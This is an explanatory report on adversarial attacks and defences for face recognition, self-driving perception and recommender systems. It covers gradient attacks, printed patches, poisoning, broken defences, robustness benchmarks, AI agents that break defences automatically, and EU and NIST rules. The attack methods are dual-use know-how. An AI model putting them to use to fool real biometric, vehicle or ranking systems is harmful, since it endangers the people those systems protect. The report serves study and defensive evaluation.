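# Adversarial attacks and defences in face recognition, automated driving and recommender systems

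## What is an adversarial attack, and how is one made?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The attacker alters either an input to the trained model or its training data. Every model makes some mistakes by accident, for example on a blurred photograph or an unfamiliar road, but an attacker searches for inputs that cause mistakes, and often finds them very close to inputs that the model handles correctly. A high score on ordinary test data is therefore weak evidence that a model will withstand an attack.

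A face recognition system computes a template, a list of numbers that represents the face, from a photograph or video frame. It compares this template with one or more stored templates and reports a match or no match. A wrong match can let a thief into someone's bank account, and a missed match can lock out the owner or let a person on a watchlist go undetected. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020 by people trying to claim pandemic unemployment benefits fraudulently. Their methods included masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people, which are cruder than the optimised inputs studied in most of the research literature.

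The perception software of an automated vehicle uses camera images and, in many designs, readings from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. It lists nearby objects with their type and position. Other software then predicts how those objects will move and plans a path, so detection errors accumulate through prediction and planning, as *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) points out. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, the vehicle can kill them, and if it detects an obstacle that does not exist, the vehicle can brake suddenly in traffic.

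A recommender system uses its users' ratings, clicks and purchases, and sometimes the text of their reviews, to give each user a ranked list of items. The harm from an error is mostly lost money and attention. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) noted in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* that recommendations can affect business decisions, which gives outsiders a reason to tamper with the recommendations.

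### Kinds of attack

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model while it is in use. The altered input is called an adversarial example. A poisoning attack alters the data from which the model learns, so the finished model already contains the fault. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes attacks of both types by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The goal may be any wrong output (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong output (a targeted attack, which is usually harder). The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the stated goal.

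In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Under NIST's definition, the attacker also knows about any defence around the model, and can design an attack to beat it, which is called an adaptive attack. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study white-box attacks because they show the worst that can happen. A black-box attacker can't see inside the model and can at most submit inputs and read the answers. Grey-box attacks lie in between, for example when the attacker knows the type of model but not its parameters. Biggio and Roli argue that even a black-box attacker knows something, since anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and can guess what sort of pictures its developers used for training.

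Research on adversarial attacks dates back to at least 2004, when two groups showed that changing a few words could get spam past a linear filter and leave the message readable. Many accounts give 2014 as the starting date, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) repeat the correction in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Poisoning followed in 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms. Researchers later discovered that deep neural networks, the models behind modern image recognition, have the same weakness in an extreme form. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, changed photographs so slightly that people could hardly see a difference, and the classifier AlexNet labelled the results "ostrich". They coined the term "adversarial examples". Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017),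 in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, independently developed a similar method and used it to get malicious PDF files past detectors.

### Why many tiny changes add up

The effect is easiest to see in a linear model. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Suppose a model multiplies each value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds the results to get a score, and the average absolute weight is 0.001. An attacker wants to lower the score but may change each value by at most a limit called epsilon ($\varepsilon$). Let $\varepsilon$ be 2/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, or two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

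The best plan is to lower every value that has a positive weight and raise every value that has a negative one. Each shift then takes $\varepsilon|w_i|$ off the score, and none of them cancel:

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \frac{2}{255}\times 150{,}528\times 0.001 \approx 1.18$$

A single value contributes about eight millionths. The total is large only because there are so many values and they all change the score in the same direction. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that two faces match, a fall of 1.18 from a starting score of 0.5 lowers the probability of a match from 62% to about 34%.

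Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because the effects of the individual shifts mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same absolute size and each shift goes up or down at random, the typical change in the score grows with the square root of the number of values and comes to about 0.003. The designed change is 388 times as large. Szegedy and colleagues found a similar gap in tests on handwritten digits. Accuracy was still about 50% under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, but it fell to zero under much fainter designed changes.

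Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) generalised this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Changing each of $n$ inputs by $\varepsilon$ can move the score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute weight. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, this shift grows with the number of inputs, provided $m$ does not shrink as $n$ rises. They proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly.

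That explanation is in doubt. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks behave along the direction of an attack and found significantly more non-linearity there than along a random direction, the opposite of what the theory assumes. NIST mentions another explanation, that models rely on features of an image that help to classify it but do not match human perception. Even if the theory from Goodfellow and colleagues is wrong, many small shifts still add up, and the attack they built on that arithmetic still works.

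### Gradient attacks

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but it has something that plays the same part locally. Training relies on a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, a number that is high when a model with parameters $\theta$ gives a poor answer for input $x$ with true label $y$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, lists how fast the loss rises as each input value rises. For a small change $\delta$,

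$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\sum_i \delta_i\,(\nabla_x L)_i$$

This is the linear model again, with the gradient in place of the weights. If no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, the sum is largest when every value moves the full distance in the direction of its gradient's sign:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y))$$

Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It requires one gradient calculation, the same operation that training performs millions of times. They tested it on black-and-white images of digits with $\varepsilon$ at 0.25, which changes the images visibly but leaves the digits legible. One of their networks got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on randomly perturbed images barely helped, as two networks trained this way got 86.2% and 90.4%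 of the attacked digits wrong.

One step is crude, because the gradient changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\right)$$

The projection $\Pi$ resets any value that differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$ to the nearest value within that limit, and in practice it keeps every pixel within the valid range. Attackers usually start from a random point inside the limit and may repeat the search from several random points. With a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image, the formula reduces to the fast gradient sign method. For a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for the desired wrong label instead of raising the loss for the true one. Against a face recognition system, a natural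 choice is to reduce the distance between the attacker's template and the victim's.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark that shows how much the extra steps matter. With $\varepsilon$ at 16/255, one step fooled a standard image classifier on 49.2% of test images, and ten smaller steps fooled it on 99.6%.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether a cleverer search would find much worse inputs. They ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do significantly better. This result is a large part of why projected gradient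 descent became a standard test, although the experiment cannot rule out rare, much worse inputs that the search missed.

### Attacks without access to the model

Computing the gradient directly requires the model's parameters, which operators of commercial systems do not release. An attacker can instead estimate the gradient from the system's outputs for many queries, or attack a surrogate, a model the attacker owns, and hope that the result also works on the target. Researchers call this second effect transfer. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, a 2014 book chapter, already reported that a surrogate trained on substitute data was enough to evade a target classifier reliably.

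Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one network also caused errors in networks with different designs, and even in networks trained on a separate half of the dataset. Across six digit classifiers, examples made for one model caused error rates in another that ranged from 2% to 87%.

An attack that succeeds on the surrogate can still fail on other models. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the ten-step attack fooled the surrogate on 99.6% of images but fooled seven other undefended models on only 7.5% to 36.5%. The one-step attack was much weaker on the surrogate but fooled each of the other models more often. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the repeated steps exploit peculiarities of the surrogate that other models do not share. Later methods reduce overfitting by averaging gradients over many altered copies of the image, and the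 best of these reached 90.6% to 98.8% on the same seven models. Those figures use a limit eight times as large as the one in the worked example above and count any wrong label as a success.

Transfer also depends on which surrogate the attacker picks. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested 3,540 pairings of 60 detectors and found more transfer between models that shared a network design or training data. Attacks made with one surrogate may therefore rarely succeed against a model that is vulnerable to attacks made with another, and keeping a model's design secret does not prove that it is safe. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes that transfer attacks carry no guarantee of success.

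### Patterns that survive printing

The attacks described so far assume that the attacker controls the exact pixel values. Someone who sticks a printed pattern on a sign or wears it on glasses lacks that control, because angle, distance and light all change the pixels before the model receives them. Early adversarial examples often stopped working after minor changes of this kind.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this by building the changes into the search, a method they named expectation over transformation. Let $T$ be a range of possible transformations, such as rotations, rescalings and shifts in brightness, and let $t$ be one drawn at random. The attacker looks for the altered object $x'$ that maximises

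$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\log P(y_{\text{target}}\mid t(x'))-\lambda\, d(t(x'),t(x))\right]$$

The first term is the average log-probability the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label. The second penalises visible difference from the original $x$, weighted by $\lambda$. At each step the attacker draws a fresh batch of transformations, applies them to the current pattern, and adjusts the pattern in the direction that helps most on average. A change that works from only one angle contributes little to the average, so the search favours changes that work from most angles.

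For solid objects, the transformations included camera noise, the colour errors of a 3D printer and a simulated camera view of the object. Athalye and colleagues printed a turtle with a pattern meant to make a standard classifier label it a rifle, and photographed it 100 times from varied viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in 2. A baseball patterned to be classified as an espresso was labelled as one in 59 of 100 photographs. Both were white-box attacks on a classifier alone, not on a product.

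The wider the range of conditions an attack must withstand, the larger and more visible the change to the object generally has to be. Many physical attacks make no attempt to hide the change and use an adversarial patch, a confined pattern within which colours can vary freely. The simulated conditions must also resemble the real ones. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) lists sensor noise, optics, autofocus and a manufacturer's undisclosed image processing among the factors that purely digital tests fail to represent.

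### Poisoning as a two-level problem

In an evasion attack the model stays fixed and the attacker searches over inputs. Poisoning is harder to plan, because the attacker's data change the model itself. The usual formulation has two levels:

$$\max_{D_p\in\mathcal{C}}\; G(\theta^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*\in\arg\min_\theta L(D\cup D_p,\theta)$$

The attacker chooses poisoned data $D_p$ from a permitted set $\mathcal{C}$, for example at most 50 fake accounts. The operator trains the model on the genuine data $D$ and the poisoned data together, which gives parameters $\theta^*$. The function $G$ measures how well the trained model serves the attacker's goal.

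A very simple recommender shows both levels. Suppose it predicts a single rating for an item by choosing the number with the smallest total squared error. That number is the average of the item's ratings. Twenty genuine ratings average 3.0. An attacker who can add five ratings raises the prediction most by making them all 5, which brings it to 3.4. In this case, the attacker can calculate the result of training with a one-line formula.

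There is no such shortcut for a deep network, so every change to the poisoned data requires retraining. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) explains that a direct search could take thousands of rounds, which is impractical for a large system. Attackers therefore estimate the effect of training without fully solving the inner problem, using methods such as those in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025). Exact treatments mostly deal with simpler models. For example, *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) treats poisoning as a game between attacker and learner.

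Optimising poisoned points goes back to *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). According to *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a single poisoned sample in that work raised a digit classifier's error to between 15% and 20%, but the attacker needed full knowledge of the algorithm and its training data. The attacker's goal also affects how easily poisoning is detected. NIST observes that poisoning which damages a model's overall performance usually shows up in routine accuracy checks. An attack that changes the output for only a few chosen cases, such as one product's place in a ranking, may not show up as clearly.

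### Goals and points of entry in the three systems

In face recognition, an attacker tries either to be accepted as someone else (impersonation) or to avoid being recognised as themselves (dodging). *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes attacks of both kinds that use stickers, glasses, make-up or projected light. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) adds attacks that digitally alter the image itself.

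A hiding attack makes a vehicle's detector miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it report one that is not there. According to *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, printed posters on the road can cause these errors in camera-based detection and cost less than the equipment needed to alter LiDAR data. The LiDAR attacks in *ATLAS* (2026) need only a laser transmitter near the road and the sensor's published scan pattern, with no access to the model.

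Attackers of recommender systems mostly want to push an item up the rankings. *IndirectAD* (2025) assumes an attacker who knows part of the training data and can open new accounts. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) adds invented review text to the ratings in fake profiles.

| System | Attacker's goal | Typical access | Point of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
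| Face recognition | Impersonation | Full model, a surrogate, or the system's answers; usually images of the victim | Worn or projected pattern; altered digital image |
| Face recognition | Dodging | Full model or a surrogate | Sticker, glasses or make-up; altered photograph |
| Driving, cameras | Hiding or appearing attack | Full model or a surrogate | Printed patch or poster in the camera's view |
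| Driving, LiDAR | Hiding or appearing attack | No model access in the roadside case; published scan pattern | Laser pulses that add or remove measured points |
| Recommender system | Promotion of a chosen item | No model internals; part of the interaction data | New accounts with invented ratings, clicks or reviews |

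## How is a defence tested against an attacker who knows it?

An attacker tunes an attack to a particular model, and a defence changes the model. An old attack may then fail only because nobody has retuned it. Success against published attacks is therefore weak evidence for a defence, because an attacker who learns how the defence works can design a new attack.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack. A better attack can only lower this figure, so every measured value is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best possible attack. A lower limit requires a mathematical proof, which certified defences provide.

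In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call robustness a negative goal, since the defender must show that no attack within the stated limits works. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, from cryptography, and assume that the attacker knows the design. A defender may keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers for each input, if it is easy to replace and the attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who do not know the defence exists, since resisting them is a bare minimum.

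### Gradient masking: the example of rounding

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest of eight evenly spaced levels before the image reaches the classifier, which is meant to remove small changes. If $g$ is the rounding and $f$ is the classifier, the defended model computes $f(g(x))$ for an image $x$. Because $g$ is flat except at its jumps, its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and so is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Projected gradient descent moves each pixel by $\alpha$ times the sign of its gradient, which is now zero, so the attack never leaves its starting point and the defence appears to block it completely.

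The adversarial examples are still there. Take the linear model from the previous section, with 150,528 input values, an average absolute weight of 0.001 and a limit $\varepsilon$ of 2/255. Eight levels between 0 and 1 lie 1/7 apart, with seven thresholds between them. If the pixel values are spread evenly, shifting each by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction pushes a fraction $7\varepsilon$ of them over a threshold. That is 5.5%, or about 8,264 values. Each of these jumps by a full 1/7, so the score falls by about

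$$8{,}264\times\frac{1}{7}\times 0.001\approx 1.18$$

The fall is the same without the defence, because rounding cancels most of the shifts but enlarges the rest enough to compensate.

The attacker only needs to find the harmful direction. Since $g(x)$ is close to $x$, the attacker can treat the rounding as the identity function when computing gradients:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

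The attacker runs the defended model with its rounding step and skips the rounding only in the backward pass, when the software calculates the gradient. This makes each step of the attack slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but on average they lead in a useful direction. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, named this method backward pass differentiable approximation. For defences whose output is not close to their input, the attacker replaces the defence in the backward pass with a smooth function that resembles it. Using the substitute in the forward pass as well worked far less well or not at all.

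They tried the method on five image transformations, including rounding and JPEG compression, that an earlier paper had proposed as defences. In its designers' tests, the strongest had kept accuracy above 60% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The new attack reduced accuracy to 0%. In 2020, *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* tested six earlier preprocessing defences in the same way, and five had less than 5% accuracy after 50 rounds of the attack. It also proposes a replacement defence that distorts the image so much, and so randomly, that the identity function is no longer a good approximation. This blocks this particular attack, but one that uses a better approximation might still succeed.

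This failure is generally called gradient masking, where the model lacks useful gradients but the adversarial examples remain. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes that designers build into defences. Some defences include a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. Some add randomness, so a single gradient calculation is misleading. Others run the image through so many successive computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes.

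Masking can even make a defence weaker than a simpler one. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, explained below, and measured 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images of ten kinds of object. An attack by Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training alone kept.

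### Randomised defences and detectors

A randomised defence might randomly resize and pad each image before classifying it. A gradient calculated for one random draw is unreliable for the next, so the attacker uses expectation over transformation, the method that produced the printed turtle in the previous section. At each step, the attacker calculates the gradients for several random draws and follows their average.

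The designers of the resizing defence had called an attack over many random patterns computationally impossible, and their own strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0.0% by averaging gradients over random patterns, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Averaging ten gradients per step was enough to defeat another defence, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

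The same mistake has recurred with diffusion purification, a newer defence that uses an image generator to clean the input before classification. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that its apparent robustness collapses once the attacker calculates the gradients correctly and draws enough random samples.

Detectors take a different approach: they try to recognise adversarial examples and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, showed how to attack the classifier and the detector together. Suppose the classifier gives scores $Z_F(x)_1,\dots,Z_F(x)_N$ to $N$ classes, and the detector gives a score $Z_D(x)$ that is positive when it considers the image adversarial. They merged the two into a single classifier with one extra class:

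$$G(x)_i=\begin{cases}Z_F(x)_i & i\le N\\ (Z_D(x)+1)\,\max_j Z_F(x)_j & i=N+1\end{cases}$$

When the highest ordinary class score is positive, $G$ gives the extra class the top score if the detector raises an alarm, and an ordinary class the top score if it does not. An ordinary targeted attack on $G$ therefore finds images that get the wrong label and also pass the detector. One detector had caught 98% of adversarial digits made without taking it into account. The attack on $G$ evaded that detector every time, and the average size of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

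Hiding the detector does not solve the problem. Carlini and Wagner also considered an attacker who knows the type of detector but not its parameters. This attacker trains a surrogate detector and relies on inputs that fool the surrogate also fooling the real one. Stacking several detectors does not help much either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combinations of weak defences and found them not significantly harder to beat than the individual defences.

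### Broken defences, 2017 to 2020

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all ten. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against attacks that made no attempt to evade them. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Several performed well on handwritten digits but poorly on CIFAR-10, so Carlini and Wagner warn against testing on digits alone.

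A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against white-box attacks. Seven of the defences relied on spoiling the gradients that attackers use. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The two defences that were not broken both used adversarial training.

Researchers responded by testing more carefully, and the share of defence papers that included an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then examined thirteen defences from top conferences, almost all of which had passed their designers' adaptive tests. They defeated every defence and reduced most to the accuracy of an undefended or baseline model. They contacted the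 designers of each defence, and all but one replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried, and they used only known tools. A typical error was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without considering what the new defence had changed. Another was to maximise a loss that did not measure whether the attack succeeded, so even a perfect search could end on a correctly classified image.

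These counts show that expert reviewers could not tell a working defence from a broken one by reading the paper, and that an adaptive test by the designers was not enough to establish that a defence worked. They do not give a failure rate for defences in general, because Tramèr and colleagues chose which defences to study so as to illustrate different ideas.

### Steps of a sound evaluation

Carlini and colleagues published a long checklist and asked readers not to follow it mechanically, since a useless defence could pass every item. Together with the later work, their advice amounts to roughly this procedure:

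1. State the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes precisely enough that someone else could prove the claim wrong.
2. Measure accuracy on unaltered inputs. For a detector, also report how many genuine inputs it rejects.
3. Attack the complete defence, including preprocessing and detectors. Replace steps that block the gradient and average over randomness.
4. Choose a loss that rises only as the attack gets closer to success.
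5. Increase the number of steps until further steps make no difference, and try different step sizes and starting points.
6. Add attacks of other kinds, including some that use no gradients and some made on a surrogate.
7. Count an input as safe only if it survives every attack.
8. Release the code and the trained model so that others can try.

The seventh step can greatly change a result. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 to 50 in a set of 100, and another succeeds on images 51 to 100. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can try both reduces it to 0%.

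A faulty evaluation often gives itself away, because some results are impossible or very unlikely if the attack is working properly.

| Warning sign | What is probably wrong |
|---|---|
| One large step succeeds more often than many small ones | The longer search is stuck |
| A black-box attack beats the white-box attack | The gradient is misleading, since a white-box attacker could have run the black-box attack too |
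| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed | The gradient attack is searching in the wrong direction |
| A larger limit on the changes does not raise the success rate | The search is not using the extra freedom |
| Unlimited changes do not succeed every time | The attack is broken, since it could turn the image into a different object |

Thermometer encoding showed one of these signs before anyone broke it. In its designers' tests, adversarial examples transferred from another model reduced its accuracy to 67%, while a white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

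### Why adversarial training has lasted

Adversarial training teaches a model to classify adversarial examples correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

Here $S$ is the set of permitted changes, such as all changes of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel. The attacker looks for the change that most increases the current model's loss (the inner maximum), and the defender adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to keep that loss low (the outer minimum). In each round of training, the software attacks a batch of images with projected gradient descent, then updates the model on the altered images with their correct labels. The next round attacks the updated model, so the altered images are always tailored to the current parameters. With ten attack steps, a round needs about eleven gradient calculations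 instead of the one needed in ordinary training.

Adversarial training leaves the model's gradients useful to the attacker, but attacks succeed less often because the model has learned to resist them. Mądry and colleagues measured 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks they tried. Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate the claim a year later, and the public leaderboard described below lists the paper's entry at 44.04%. The method owes much of its reputation to losing only about two points in a period when the robust accuracy of other defences fell to zero.

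The formula describes a guarantee, but training only approximates it, because projected gradient descent may miss the worst change. A weak inner attack makes the approximation much worse. A model trained only on single-step attacks can learn to mask its gradients and then fail against a longer search. This also happened with thermometer encoding, whose designers trained against an attack that did not work well on it. Talluri cites newer evidence that TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, can also mask gradients under some training settings.

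Protection is also largely limited to the changes in $S$. A model trained on small changes to every pixel gains little protection against other kinds of change. Talluri reports that in a benchmark of 16 models and nine types of attack, accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing. Mądry and colleagues found that robust models need much larger networks. Robust models also usually lose accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 models with conventionally trained networks of the same or similar design and found an average loss of 7.59 percentage points.

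### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, so results from different papers are hard to compare. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are improved versions of projected gradient descent. They start with large steps, halve the step size when progress slows, and resume from the best image found so far. The third, FAB, is another white-box attack, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients.

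The two gradient attacks differ in their loss. The usual loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the true label. When $p_y$ is almost 1, the gradient is so small that a computer rounds it to zero. A model can get into this state simply by having very large class scores, which do not change its decisions. Croce and Hein found a published defence of this kind and got a much more accurate result just by dividing its scores by a constant. Their second loss makes this unnecessary:

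$$\text{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the true label's score $z_y$ minus the highest score among the other labels, and the denominator is the highest score overall minus the third-highest. If a model multiplies all its scores by 1,000, the factor cancels out.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models. They present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. Talluri mentions a later method that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

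RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Its best-known track uses CIFAR-10 and lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The leaderboard also records each defence's lowest accuracy under any known attack, which can be much lower than its accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Entry | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
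| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Top entry (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse added to the top entry | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |

MeanSparse is an operation added to the top model after training. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to raise the model's accuracy by 1.57 percentage points, to 75.28%. An attack that approximated the operation when computing gradients, as is done for rounding, reduced accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the model without MeanSparse. Bunzel still lists it as the most robust model because of the AutoAttack result. Defences that happen to interfere with a fixed test tend to score too well on it.

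Progress on this track has slowed or moved elsewhere. In July 2026, Bunzel counted 98 robust models on the leaderboard, all from 2018 to 2024. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues describe the top entry, which they trained with 300 million synthetic images. They predict that larger models and more data will raise robust accuracy only slowly, up to a ceiling of about 90%. They estimate that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacks within the limit change these tiny images so much that the original label no longer fits.

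Even the best model fails on more than a quarter of the test images, including the 6.32% that it gets wrong without any attack. The result is also weak evidence of how well a model would handle stickers on faces or posters on roads, which change a few pixels a lot instead of every pixel slightly. Carlini and colleagues accept that testing with small changes does not match real threats well, but they defend it as a useful first test because a model that fails it will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings. Adversarial patches have a separate benchmark.

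### Can AI agents do the testing?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that no one could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. Language models that can write and run code by themselves, known as AI agents, now cast doubt on that conclusion.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of published defences and asked them to produce adversarial images. The strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of the defences that a teacher had rewritten as easy-to-study exercises, but only 37% of real research defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke almost as many of the exercises (75%) but only 13% of the real defences. Results on the exercises are therefore a poor guide to performance on real code.

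In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) narrowed more than 600,000 papers down to 211 suitable ones with public code, but could get the code from only 46 of them to run. This gave them 51 real implementations, to which they added 24 exercises from a Google course. An agent succeeded if it cut accuracy to less than half its normal level. It worked in four stages: run the defence as a single function, make that function produce gradients, attack with one step, and then attack with many.

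The best agent on real code at that time, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed the first of these stages for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Half of its 40 failures came at the first stage, before any attack had begun. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow software library. The agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

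These results are now old. The benchmark's public attack logs stop at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from 2025, as does Opus 4. Because so many failures came from handling messy code, the figures probably understate what current agents can do. *Claudini* (2026) reports that newer agents, set to attack language models, devised algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. It proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum test for any defence. If the approach works equally well on image classifiers, designers will no longer be able to argue that adaptive testing takes too much work, and attackers will have the same tools.

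### Legal requirements

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including data poisoning and adversarial examples. It sets no minimum robust accuracy and names no test method, so it does not expressly require adaptive testing. But a provider could find it hard to argue that a defence is appropriate if it has tested the defence only against attackers who do not know about it.

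The duty applies differently to the three kinds of system in this report. Remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, is on the Act's high-risk list, but a system that only confirms a person's claimed identity is not. The Act leaves the detailed requirements for cars to vehicle approval law. Ordinary shopping and film recommenders are not on the high-risk list.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the start date of these duties for most high-risk systems, and August 2027 for those built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a provider has to check its deadline in the version of the Act currently in force.

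NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning defines attacks, including adaptive ones, and describes possible defences and their limits. It is voluntary guidance for developers and testers, so it does not legally require anyone to run adaptive tests.

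## How do altered faces and images fool face recognition?

A face recognition system works in several steps, and an altered face has to get through all of them. A detector first finds the face and draws a box around it. The system then aligns the face: it locates five landmarks (the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth) and rotates, scales and shifts the picture until they lie at standard positions. It crops the result to a small square, often 112 by 112 pixels, and a neural network $f$ converts the square into a template. Finally, the system compares this template with a stored one, usually by their cosine similarity:

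$$s(a,b)=\frac{f(a)\cdot f(b)}{\|f(a)\|\,\|f(b)\|}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are two face images. Each template is a vector, or arrow, in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and $s$ is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The value of $s$ is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 for most pairs of different people. The system reports a match if $s$ is above a threshold $\tau$.

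The operator sets the threshold $\tau$ by choosing a tolerable false match rate (FMR), then comparing many pairs of different people to find the value that gives it. Each model needs its own value. For example, *Flux-Guard* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used thresholds from 0.167 to 0.409 for four models, all meant to give an FMR of 1%.

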